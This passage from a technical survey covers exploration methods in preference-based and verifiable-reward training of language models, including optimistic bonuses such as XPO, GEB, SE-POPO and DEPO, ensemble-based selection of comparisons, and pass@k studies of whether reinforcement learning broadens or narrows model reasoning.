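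Li, Oh and Li acknowledge that the implemented versions work despite the flaw in the general formula. XPO's bonus also passes their own test for optimism, which requires a bonus to push an answer's probability up more strongly, or down more weakly, the less often earlier policies wrote that answer. Their analysis uses the reference model to represent the earlier policies. Averaged over reference answers, XPO's bonus is $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log\pi]$, and its slope for answer $y$ is $-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, so the downward push is strongest for answers the reference model writes often.

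### GEB

The replacement that Li, Oh and Li propose, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), is a family of terms built to pass this test. With the usual KL penalty, they try three versions, averaged over the reference model's answers:

$$-\pi(y\mid x),\qquad \frac{1}{\pi(y\mid x)},\qquad \operatorname{arctanh}\big(1-\pi(y\mid x)\big).$$

All three grow as familiar answers become less likely, and $-\log\pi$, the XPO and SELM term, is in the same family. For standard RLHF, GEB is therefore more a generalisation of XPO than a correction. It offers more when a developer replaces the KL penalty with another measure of distance, such as the Hellinger distance. The old formula is counterproductive there because it favours answers the reference model already writes often. In practice, GEB applies its bonus only to rejected answers so that it doesn't reduce the probability of preferred ones.

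*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* tests whether the bonus changes what the policy writes. After three rounds, GEB policies sampled more text that was unlikely under the reference model than DPO policies did. But their wording was not noticeably more varied. The share of distinct two-word sequences in their output was between 0.269 and 0.274, compared with 0.270 for DPO.

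The paper also recommends a size for the bonus. Results were stable when the bonus was between a hundredth and a millionth of the main loss. A bonus at the bottom of that range seems unlikely to affect training much, so the bonus may not account for all of the improvement.

GEB's clearest gain came from training on problems chosen to need exploration. The team started with about 17,000 maths problems and removed the 5,000 that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved within two attempts. They trained on the rest, using pairs of one correct and one wrong answer as judged by an automatic checker. Given 16 attempts per problem, the DPO model solved 57.8% of OlympiadBench, and the GEB models solved between 64.6% and 65.8%. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, the DPO model solved 23.2% and the GEB models between 28.2% and 29.5%. These results fit the theory, which predicts the largest benefit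 where good answers are rare. However, the checker marks unusual solutions as reliably as common ones, and a learned reward model may not.

### Large differences in reward and SE-POPO

XPO's bound on the gap between its policy and the best one contains the factor $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards, and changing the size of the bonus does not remove this factor. The bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so the number needed to guarantee a given gap grows like $e^{4R}$.

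The cause lies in the Bradley-Terry model. Two equally good stories each win 50% of the time, and if one improves by half a point, it wins 62% of the time. A few dozen labels can detect that difference. A story that is already 5 points better than its rival wins 99.3% of the time, and a half-point improvement raises that to 99.6%. Detecting this takes dozens of times as many labels. XPO always compares the policy's story with one from the reference model, so the better the policy becomes, the less each label reveals about how to improve it further.

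Chen and colleagues address this with SE-POPO, which replaces the comparison model as training goes on:

1. Start with the reference model as the comparison model.
2. Train a policy for a block of rounds. In each round, the current policy and the comparison model each write one answer, and a rater picks the better one.
3. Make the resulting policy the comparison model for the next block, and repeat for about $R$ blocks.

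Each block needs to improve on its comparison model by only a constant amount, so no block has to measure a large difference in reward.

They also changed the bonus. The full version rewards the policy for its predicted chance of beating the comparison model, instead of its predicted reward. Computing this requires new samples during every update, which was too slow, so the team kept only one part of it:

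$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $y'$ comes from the comparison model. Training maximises this, so it lowers the probability of familiar answers, as XPO does, but with diminishing returns. At $\beta=0.1$, making an answer a million times less likely than under the reference model raises the expression from 0.5 to 0.8, and it can never exceed 1.

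The number of comparisons SE-POPO needs grows as $R^7$ rather than exponentially in $R$. At $R=5$, $R^7$ is about 78,000 and $e^{4R}$ is about 485 million. These figures show how the two bounds scale, but they omit every other factor, so they don't predict how many labels either method would use. The main theorem assumes that preferences are linear in a fixed set of features, though an appendix relaxes this assumption. The theorem also requires $\beta$ to shrink as training gets longer, so it has little bearing on a developer who keeps a strong KL penalty.

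In a separate test, Chen and colleagues trained two models with iterative DPO. The first model's training pairs had both answers drawn from the current policy, while the second's had one drawn from the reference model. After three rounds, their win rates against the starting model were 91.2% and 89.4%, so the second did slightly worse, as predicted. The paper's average rewards for that round favor the second model, but the two numbers appear to have been swapped. The reward printed for the second model matches that of the iterative DPO model in the main experiment, whose win rate is almost the same as the first model's. In theory, XPO's warning against drawing both answers from the current policy still applies. SE-POPO avoids doing so by holding the comparison model fixed within each block.

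### DEPO and uncertainty from past comparisons

XPO, GEB and SE-POPO treat an answer as familiar if the reference or comparison model wrote it, rather than measuring uncertainty directly. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published in May 2026, proposes a method called DEPO that calculates which kinds of comparison the raters have already made.

DEPO describes each answer with a list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$. It runs the answer through a frozen copy of the policy, averages the activity of the last layer over the answer's tokens, and compresses the result with a fixed random projection. A comparison then has the features $\psi=\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')$. After $t$ comparisons, DEPO computes an uncertainty radius $b_t$, which is SpannerSampling's measure of unfamiliarity times a multiplier $\gamma_t$. The matrix $V_t$ keeps track of past comparisons:

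$$V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s=1}^{t}\psi_s\psi_s^\top,\qquad b_t=\gamma_t\sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1}\psi}.$$

Suppose there are only two features, length and sadness, with $\lambda=1$. Raters have judged 99 pairs that differ by one unit in length and not at all in sadness. The matrix is then diagonal, with 100 for length and 1 for sadness. For another such pair, the square root is $\sqrt{1/100}=0.1$. For a pair that differs by one unit only in sadness, it is 1, so DEPO treats that comparison as ten times as uncertain. After one judgement on such a pair, the value for sadness drops to 0.71. DEPO puts the radius into the training loss instead of using it to decide which pairs to send for judgement.

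The theory also gives a value for the multiplier $\gamma_t$ that would make $b_t$ a valid upper limit on the error in the reward difference, but this value grows exponentially with the reward scale. The implementation instead sets $\gamma_t$ to a constant divided by the typical square root in past data. This keeps the usual size of DEPO's radius steady as labels accumulate, so the radius shows which comparisons are uncertain relative to others.

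DEPO's practical bonus resembles SE-POPO's, with the radius added inside $\sigma$. The printed formula has a plus sign before the log-ratio, where Chen and colleagues have a minus. With the plus sign, the bonus would make past answers from the comparison model more likely, and would do so least where the radius is large, which contradicts the method's purpose. A minus sign fits that purpose, because the bonus then lowers the probability of past answers, but less strongly when the comparison was unusual and the radius is therefore large. When the model being trained gives an answer the same probability as the reference model does, this downward push is about a fifth weaker at a radius of 1 than at a radius of 0.1.

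This matches the fault DEPO was designed to correct, which is that a policy may abandon a kind of answer after a few unlucky judgements. The uncertainty still applies to pairs that raters have already judged, so an untried answer gains only the probability that other answers lose. The paper proves a bound on DEPO's regret that depends on how varied the collected comparisons are, and reports consistent gains over strong baselines.

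### How large the gains are

The chatbot experiments for XPO, SE-POPO and GEB all trained a supervised version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters for three rounds. The XPO experiments used 20,000 prompts per round, and the other two used prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection. In all of them, a learned preference or reward model, rather than a person, chose the better answer in each pair. The table gives win rates in per cent.

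| Test | Reported by | Iterative DPO | XPO | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | *Exploratory Preference Optimization* | 27.3 | 29.4 | |
| Arena-Hard | *Exploratory Preference Optimization* | 24.9 | 27.2 | |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Chen and colleagues | 36.1 | 38.2 | SE-POPO 40.1 |
| Held-out prompts, judged by the labelling model | Chen and colleagues | 72.4 | 73.0 | SE-POPO 73.3 |
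| AlpacaEval 2.0 | *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* | 25.7 | | GEB 24.9 to 28.3 |
| Held-out prompts, scored by a reward model | *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* | 73.1 | 72.4 | SELM 74.2, VPO 71.6, GEB 74.3 to 75.0 |

Most of the differences favour the bonus, but they are small. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* warns that repeating a run with a different random seed can change the chat scores by 3 to 4 points, which is more than XPO gained in either of its two tests. The paper's ICLR 2025 version describes its focus as purely theoretical and omits the experiment from the main text.

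The final bonus terms in XPO and SELM have the same form, so the difference between their scores gives another indication of the noise. SELM beat XPO by 1.8 points on held-out prompts with Llama 3, but XPO beat SELM by 2.2 points when the same team repeated the test with a Mistral model. GEB's lead over DPO was about the same size, between 1.2 and 2.6 points across the two models. The DPO baseline on AlpacaEval 2.0 varies by more than 10 points between papers, so the rest of the training set-up evidently matters far more than the bonus.

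Chen and colleagues consider the tests more realistic when the labelling model is also the judge, because in practice the same people would supply the labels and judge the result. On those tests, SE-POPO led DPO by only 1.0 point, compared with 4.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model is the judge.

These methods are mainly meant to need fewer human judgements. The table isn't a direct test of this, because within each paper the methods received similar amounts of feedback. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* compares XPO with a published model whose training used four times as many generated answers. XPO scored lower on AlpacaEval 2.0 (29.4 against 31.7) and higher on Arena-Hard (27.2 against 23.1). But plain DPO with the smaller number of answers also beat that model on Arena-Hard, so the bonus can't be the only reason for XPO's higher score there.

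### Collecting optimistically and releasing cautiously

Optimism steers the policy towards text about which the reward model has the least evidence, which is the purpose during data collection. In the bear example, the policy might write garbled text a quarter of the time, and a few judgements would be enough to correct it. But a user who asked for a bear story would not benefit from the experiment, so when the policy is answering users, uncertainty about an answer's quality is a reason for caution.

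The correction can only be as accurate as the labels, which came from a fixed reward model in the chatbot experiments. When the same model also scores the final policy, the results can't reveal the reward model's errors on unfamiliar text.

A developer could separate the two roles by training two policies. The first trains with a positive $\alpha$ and writes answers for people to judge. After the last round, the developer trains a second policy on all the comparisons, starting from the reference model and with $\alpha$ at zero or below, and releases only this second policy to users.

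With a negative $\alpha$, XPO's bonus becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's answers, because the term to minimise is $-|\alpha|\sum\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$. If nobody has judged surreal stories or garbled text, this term moves probability from both back to happy and sad stories. If raters have preferred surreal stories, the DPO part of the loss can keep them likely. The released policy can therefore keep the preferred answers that the first policy produced, while staying close to the reference model on answers nobody has judged.

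Each half of this arrangement has some support. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* cites another 2024 method that applies a similar bonus with the opposite sign to make offline RLHF more cautious. SpannerSampling, a related combination with a proof, seeks out unfamiliar comparisons and then ignores predicted rewards wherever it has little data. But the experiments with XPO, GEB and SE-POPO all tested policies trained with the optimistic bonus, so they don't show whether a second, cautious policy would keep the gains.

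In Google DeepMind's comparison of online and offline training, a policy learned little from pairs of excellent answers that were far from its own. A cautious policy trained on an optimistic policy's pairs could have the same difficulty. Collecting a last batch of human labels on the cautious policy's own answers would reduce the mismatch and show, before users see those answers, whether people prefer them.

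## Choosing the comparisons that teach the reward model most

XPO and similar methods add a bonus that changes what the policy writes. A developer can also have an ordinary policy write more answers than raters will see, then show raters the two whose comparison should teach the reward model most. The 2017 work on robots and Atari games chose video clips this way, using disagreement among three reward predictors. Early language-model projects dropped the idea, but several groups have since returned to it, and one reports needing only a tenth as many labels.

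### What disagreement measures

Suppose three reward models each predict the chance that a rater will prefer the first of two bear stories. For pair A they all predict 0.5, and for pair B they predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. As in the earlier example with video clips, the average is 0.5 for both pairs, but the variance is 0 for A and about 0.107 for B.

The variance has a precise meaning if we treat the $K$ models as equally plausible accounts of the raters. A label is then a yes-or-no outcome with average probability $\bar p$, and its total variance splits into two parts:

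$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac1K\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)+\frac1K\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)^2.$$

The first part is the noise that would remain even if we knew which model was right. The second is the disagreement, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. Both pairs total 0.25, but A's total is all noise, while B's is 0.143 noise and 0.107 disagreement.

If a rater prefers the first story in pair B, Bayes' rule uses that one label to give the three models weights of 7%, 33% and 60%, and the combined prediction rises from 50% to 71%. The same label on pair A leaves the prediction at 50%, because all three models gave it the same probability.

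### Epistemic neural networks

Training dozens of complete language models to measure their disagreement would require far too much compute. An epistemic neural network is a substitute that requires less. It takes an extra input $z$, the epistemic index, and outputs a reward $r(x,y\mid z)$, so changing $z$ gives another plausible reward function.

In Dwaracherla and colleagues' version, one language model processes the prompt and answer, and ten small networks, called heads, each turn the output of its last layer into a score. The index selects the head. All ten train on the same labels, but training penalizes each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. The heads therefore tend to agree on questions the labels settle and differ on the rest.

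*Efficient Exploration at Scale* uses 100 heads. Each head adds the outputs of two small networks to a shared main score. One network has fixed random weights, and the other learns. The learning network can cancel the random one where there are many labels, but where there are few, the random network still affects the score and the heads differ. These networks add well under 5% to the size of a nine-billion-parameter reward model.

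Ordinary accuracy doesn't show whether such a network measures uncertainty well. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that their ensemble predicted single labels about as well as a normal reward model did, but was much better at predicting several labels jointly. For example, if two raters judge pair B, the three models together imply a 71% chance that the raters agree, whereas a single model that predicts 0.5 implies a 50% chance.

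### Four ways to choose a pair

Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only the reward model. They used Gemini Nano, a small Google model, to generate 100 candidate answers for each prompt. A separate reward model, built on the larger Gemini Pro, simulated the human raters. Two of its noisy judgments on the same pair matched 62% of the time on average, compared with about 73% for InstructGPT's contractors. To measure progress, they used the learned reward model to pick the best of 100 answers, then used the simulator to compare that answer with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

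They compared passive sampling with three active rules:

- Boltzmann exploration favours candidates with high predicted reward and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax picks the pair with the greatest variance across the heads.
- Double Thompson sampling picks a head at random and takes its favourite candidate, then repeats this with a new random head until it gets a different favourite.

Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance passive sampling reached with 30,000. Boltzmann exploration was the best rule the team found that used a single reward estimate, but it was well behind double Thompson sampling.

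Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The team suggests that infomax uses labels to gain information that doesn't help find the best answer. Suppose two of the 100 bear stories are incoherent and the heads disagree about which is worse. Infomax may send that pair to a rater. Double Thompson sampling rarely will, because hardly any head will rank either story first.

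In one example, the simulator preferred one answer to another 57.5% of the time. Boltzmann exploration settled on the wrong answer and never recovered, like the greedy gambler. Double Thompson sampling also sometimes ranked the two wrongly, but its confidence interval still included the right order, and it eventually corrected the mistake.

### Efficient Exploration at Scale

In March 2026 a Google DeepMind team that included three of the same researchers published a version in which the policy learns too. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* starts from a supervised Gemma model with nine billion parameters and uses 200,000 training prompts on subjects from creative writing to coding and maths. Its full algorithm, which it calls information-directed exploration, repeats four steps:

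1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. The 100 heads predict the result of all 120 possible pairs for each prompt, and the pair with the greatest variance goes to the simulated rater.
3. The 64 labels update the reward model and its heads.
4. The updated reward model trains the policy, which then answers the next 64 prompts.

In the paper's example of what step 2 selects, a prompt asks whether a comment about the water in vegetables is positive or negative. The pair with the least variance is two ways of saying "positive", so a rater's choice between them would reveal almost nothing. The pair with the most variance sets "positive" against "neutral".

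With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full algorithm matched the win rate of offline RLHF trained on 200,000 labels. Both win rates were against the supervised model on 1,000 new prompts.

### How much of the gain comes from selection

The tenfold figure compares the full algorithm with offline RLHF, and the two differ in much more than how they choose pairs. The fairest test of pair selection is a comparison with the paper's own online RLHF, which also samples 16 answers and updates both models after every 64 labels, but sends a random pair to the rater. Its reward head is simpler, though according to the paper, a larger head did not help the other algorithms.

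In the paper's curves, online RLHF performs better than offline RLHF, and information-directed exploration performs better still. The Salt's newsletter post *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* likewise concludes from them that periodic and plain online RLHF both help, but neither matches the uncertainty-guided method. Selection therefore improves results substantially in this simulator. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* describes the gains from online learning and from uncertainty-guided exploration as enormous, but it gives a multiple only for the two combined, so the tenfold saving can't be attributed to selection alone.

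The online part of the gain also reflects more than one change. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got sharply worse. The team fixed this by adding a small constant, which it calls an affirmative nudge, to the weights in the policy update. Normally, if the reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of beating another, the update weights the two answers by +0.2 and −0.2. A nudge of 0.05 would make the weights +0.25 and −0.15, so on balance training would make the sampled answers more likely. The online algorithms also train the policy on about four times as many pairs per batch of labels as the offline one, including the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers.

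Periodic RLHF is a weak baseline in the headline comparison, which uses fewer than 20,000 labels. Each period lasts 400 batches of 64, or 25,600 labels, so periodic RLHF is still in its first period at that point, and all its pairs come from the original model, as in offline RLHF. The weekly rounds that companies have used might do better than this baseline if each round collected few enough labels.

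### The thousandfold projection

The same paper projects that a million labels with its algorithm would match a billion with offline RLHF. Nobody ran either experiment. The team fitted a curve to each method's win rate after $n$ labels,

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

and extended both. The constant $a$ is the number of labels at which the win rate would be 50%, and $b$ sets how fast it climbs from there.

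The projected saving depends heavily on the ratio between the two values of $b$. For the saving to rise from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, the active method's $b$ must be about 2.2 times the offline method's. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate, whereas all the curves in Dwaracherla and colleagues' earlier study appeared to level off. A 1,000-fold saving at a million labels also requires extending the offline curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times the number of training prompts, and there is little reason to trust it that far.

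Even for the measured result, a reward model replaced human raters. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and it both supplied the labels and judged the final policies. Its choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learner also assumes. They are random, but they include no careless errors and don't drift over time. Ziegler and colleagues' raters, who favoured copied summaries because these were quick to check, would have been a harder test. The paper also says it is not meant to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

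### SEA separates the parts more clearly

In 2024, *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* combined an ensemble of reward models with a policy that kept learning. Its method, SEA, trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with a public reward model as the rater. SEA reached the same win rates as passive online training with between a fifth and a half as many labels.

SEA picks the first answer by Thompson sampling. If the raters are users of a live product, it picks the second the same way, so that both answers are likely to be good. If they are paid annotators, it picks the second answer whose comparison with the first has the greatest variance across the ensemble. In the paper's tests, the rule for live users gave the best answers during data collection, but the rule for paid annotators produced a better final policy. Choosing the pair by uncertainty alone gave the worst answers during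 collection but still produced a better final policy than the rule for live users.

An ablation on the one-billion-parameter model added the parts one at a time. Active selection did better than passive online sampling. Performance improved again when the policy also trained on labels from randomly chosen ensemble members. These labels require no human effort and push the policy toward answers that at least one member rates highly. A version with a fixed policy, as in Dwaracherla and colleagues' work, stopped improving once its reward model converged.

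### Informative pairs can be poor training data

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that the same kinds of rule can do worse than random choice. The researchers collected answers from 30 open-weight models, used an ensemble to choose two per prompt, and had a large language model score them. They used each resulting dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the change from the same eight-billion-parameter starting model, on scales from 0 to 1.

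| Rule for choosing the pair | DPO policy, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen (no labels) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column of scores and below 0.02 in the second as noise. Infomax therefore produced a clearly worse DPO policy than random selection did, and its advantage for the reward model was within the noise.

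The team designed DRTS and DeltaUCB to select pairs of answers with a large gap in quality. DRTS pairs the best answer according to one random draw from the ensemble with the worst according to another. DeltaUCB picks the pair whose gap could be largest given the ensemble's uncertainty. With either rule, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better DPO policies than 60,000 random ones.

The reason seems to be how DPO uses a comparison. Standard RLHF uses the label to train a reward model, which can then score any answer, whereas DPO also uses the two answers as training examples for the policy. If both bear stories are excellent, a label may reveal something about raters' tastes, but DPO will still train the policy against one of them. Melikidze and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling often produced such pairs. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* gives a similar explanation for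 why its rule for live users led to a weaker final policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* partly avoids the problem because its policy also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, whichever pair the rater saw.

DeltaQwen shows that the DPO gains may depend little on anyone's judgement of the answers. It pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It had the highest DPO average in the table, although its advantage came mostly from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Its reward model was much worse than one trained on random pairs, and its policies also did less well with two alternatives to DPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best in those tests.

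### Null results

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a single model instead of an ensemble. Its rule favors pairs with a large gap between their DPO-implied rewards, and one variant first selects prompts on which the policy's answers are unpredictable. In tests on small models with GPT-4 as the rater, the gap rule raised win rates by an average of 1 to 6% over random selection. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* repeated the comparison and found that the method needed far fewer labels than passive sampling at one billion parameters but performed almost the same at 6.9 billion.

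In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the variant with prompt selection on four newer models with up to seven billion parameters. They used several judges, from a weak reward model to GPT-5, and found no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took about 20 times as long. That might be acceptable when human labeling is expensive, but only if the selected labels are more useful than labels for random pairs.

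The one exception was a two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on harmlessness. With random pairs, its general benchmark scores fell by an average of 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another because some runs collapsed, while with active selection they hardly changed. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection rule. It measures unpredictability and predicted gaps, not disagreement among reward models, so their result doesn't directly contradict the DeepMind findings.

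### Tests with human labels

Gleave and Irving (2022) tested ensemble disagreement on real human choices in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They started with about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues' raters had already judged. An algorithm repeatedly took 16 random comparisons with their labels hidden and chose one label to reveal, up to a total of 4,096. Picking the pair with the greatest variance did not significantly outperform random choice over five runs. Neither did Thompson sampling or picking the pair whose predicted result was closest to 50%.

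To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a model whose exact probabilities they knew. The ensemble's disagreement predicted its errors poorly, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36. They suspect the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model and started with different weights only in the final layer. The later DeepMind studies tried to preserve more disagreement by pulling members towards separate starting weights and using frozen random networks. But those studies also replaced people with a simulator, so it isn't clear whether their success came from better ensembles or easier raters.

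A more recent study, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), is more encouraging. It chose comparisons from Anthropic's public, crowdworker-labelled preference data, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to pick the best of eight answers. Two other reward models rated these picks higher than those obtained with competing selection methods. The gain was smaller against D-optimal design, a classical statistical method for choosing measurements.

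Both studies selected from existing pairs. Gleave and Irving note that this may understate the benefit, since newly written pairs could be more informative than any in the dataset. A developer using the method would have people judge new answers picked by an uncertainty rule, but none of the language-model experiments in this section did this.

### Answers that never become candidates

All these rules rank answers that some model has already written. Dwaracherla and colleagues hope that human feedback could pick out one ingenious idea from the millions or billions a model might generate. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, however, the first 20,000 labels come from 320,000 candidate answers. If one answer in a million is ingenious, there is only a 27% chance that these candidates include at least one.

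Some answers cannot be sampled at all, because that algorithm draws every token from the policy's five most likely. If a better bear story needs the sixth most likely token at any point, the policy cannot write it until training raises that token's rank. The heads might disagree widely about the story, but they cannot score it before then.

The candidates change as the policy learns. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* lets the policy change more than standard RLHF does, because its KL penalty compares the policy with a moving average of the policy's recent versions instead of the fixed reference model. SEA also pushes the policy towards answers of uncertain quality by training it on the preferences of individual ensemble members. But both methods still need a sequence of answers that the reward model scores slightly higher at each step.

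Drawing candidates from several models, as Melikidze and colleagues did, also widens the choice. One model may often write a kind of story that another writes once in 100,000 attempts. The researchers' pipeline was expensive to run because 30 models answered every prompt. Raters still could not see a story that none of the 30 models would write.

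## Policy exploration when a program grades every answer

A model has to write an answer before anyone can judge it. This limit is easiest to study when judging takes almost no effort, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program grades every answer, for example by comparing a maths result with the known one or by running tests on code. Developers use RLVR to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

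Unlike RLHF, RLVR trains a model against a program rather than the learned judge used in preference tuning (Verma, 2026, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*). Of the three distributions in Lambert's claim, the prompts still come from a fixed collection and there are no preference data, which leaves the policy's own answers as the place to look for exploration.

Unlike a score from a frozen reward model, a program's grade adds new information, because it doesn't depend on whether the solution resembles earlier ones. The program can still make mistakes, such as accepting a correct number reached by bad reasoning or rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected format. But if the policy never writes a correct solution, every grade is the same. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) point out that common algorithms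 such as PPO and GRPO then make no progress.

### Measuring rare successes with pass@k

Researchers measure what a policy can find by repeated sampling with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
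| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.08% | 2.5% |

A training run also makes a limited number of attempts at each problem. If it goes through its problems 20 times and writes eight answers to each one every time, it makes 160 attempts per problem. A policy whose success rate on a problem stayed at 1% would have an 80% chance of solving it at least once, and at 0.1% the chance would be 15%.

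Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem 99% of the time and the second 0.01% of the time. Average pass@1 has risen from 1% to about 50%, while average pass@256 has fallen from 92% to 51%.

In practice nobody knows $p$. Researchers draw $N$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ of them includes a correct one:

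$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

With 256 answers and $k=256$, the estimate is 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise, so a single lucky answer moves a problem from unsolved to solved. A problem that the model solves on 0.27% of attempts has an even chance of getting 256 wrong answers, so 256 failures show that $p$ is small but not that it is zero.

### Do trained models solve anything new?

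In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test whether RLVR teaches models new ways to reason. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and a Llama 3.1 model (8 billion) with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on two sets of maths problems. Each model and its trained version got the same prompt, with no worked examples.

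The trained models were ahead at $k=1$ on all six maths benchmarks, but the base models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which consists of undergraduate-level questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. On a hard competition benchmark, one trained model began nearly 30 points ahead but still fell behind as $k$ grew.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right number by guessing, so the team read solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They checked the hardest problems each model still solved, those with a success rate below 5%. Each model had solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. The pattern also held for code, where guesswork almost never passes a full set of tests.

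Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. They found that distillation, where a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend the model's range. This fits the sampling explanation, because a teacher can supply solutions that the student would almost never write.

A benchmark average can't rule out that training lets a model solve some new problems while it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at individual problems and found 29 from GSM8K that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterward when it always picked the most likely token. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts, and it already succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so training needed little exploration to find those solutions.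 The paper also reports that longer training produced a modest gain in reasoning on top of a much larger improvement in formatting.

Others argue the opposite. ProRL (2025) reports gains beyond the base model, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training on a curriculum of problems.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data). They counted gains and losses separately on 976 problems from three other benchmarks. In 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 711 and failed on 265. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of those 265. After 20 epochs, it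 solved only 38 of them and failed on 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved.

Some of these changes are due to luck. If training had changed nothing, a problem solved only once across the two sets of 256 attempts would have an even chance of being solved in the later set. If a problem were solved five times, all five successes would fall in the later set only 3% of the time. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 had a single correct answer and only three had five or more. Of the 152 lost problems, 32 had at least five correct answers from the base model. The losses are therefore better established than the gains. A second set of 256 answers from the base model would show how many of the 265 problems it solves on another try, but Chen and colleagues rely on the statistical test instead.

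Their other experiment gives firmer evidence for gains. They trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on both difficult benchmarks they tested. Training only on problems with more correct answers tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of correct answers. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves no learning signal when every answer is wrong, so the team skipped that step and gave each wrong answer a reward of −1. The update then makes those answers less likely and others more likely, much as XPO's bonus shifts probability away from familiar answers. However, *Buffer Matters* reports that training collapsed when such groups were kept.

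Even this result doesn't prove that the trained model can do something the base model couldn't. If training raises a problem's success rate from 0.1% to 1%, its pass@256 rises from 23% to 92%, although the base model could already solve it. Whether a solution is new or was just very rare hardly matters for exploration, because a run with 160 attempts can't make use of a solution that takes 100,000 attempts to find. The models in these experiments had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and much larger models may behave differently.

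### Why rewarding successes narrows the policy

Chen and colleagues name overtraining as the explanation in their title. If p is the chance that a single answer is correct, the slope of pass@k with respect to p is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, which at $k=256$ is close to zero once p reaches 1/8. Once the policy solves a problem one time in eight, further training on it can make the policy more reliable but can barely raise pass@256. Yet most of the updates come from such problems. Over the 20 epochs, the share of problems with seven or eight correct answers out of eight rose from 16% to 64%.

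Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on the two larger of the three benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

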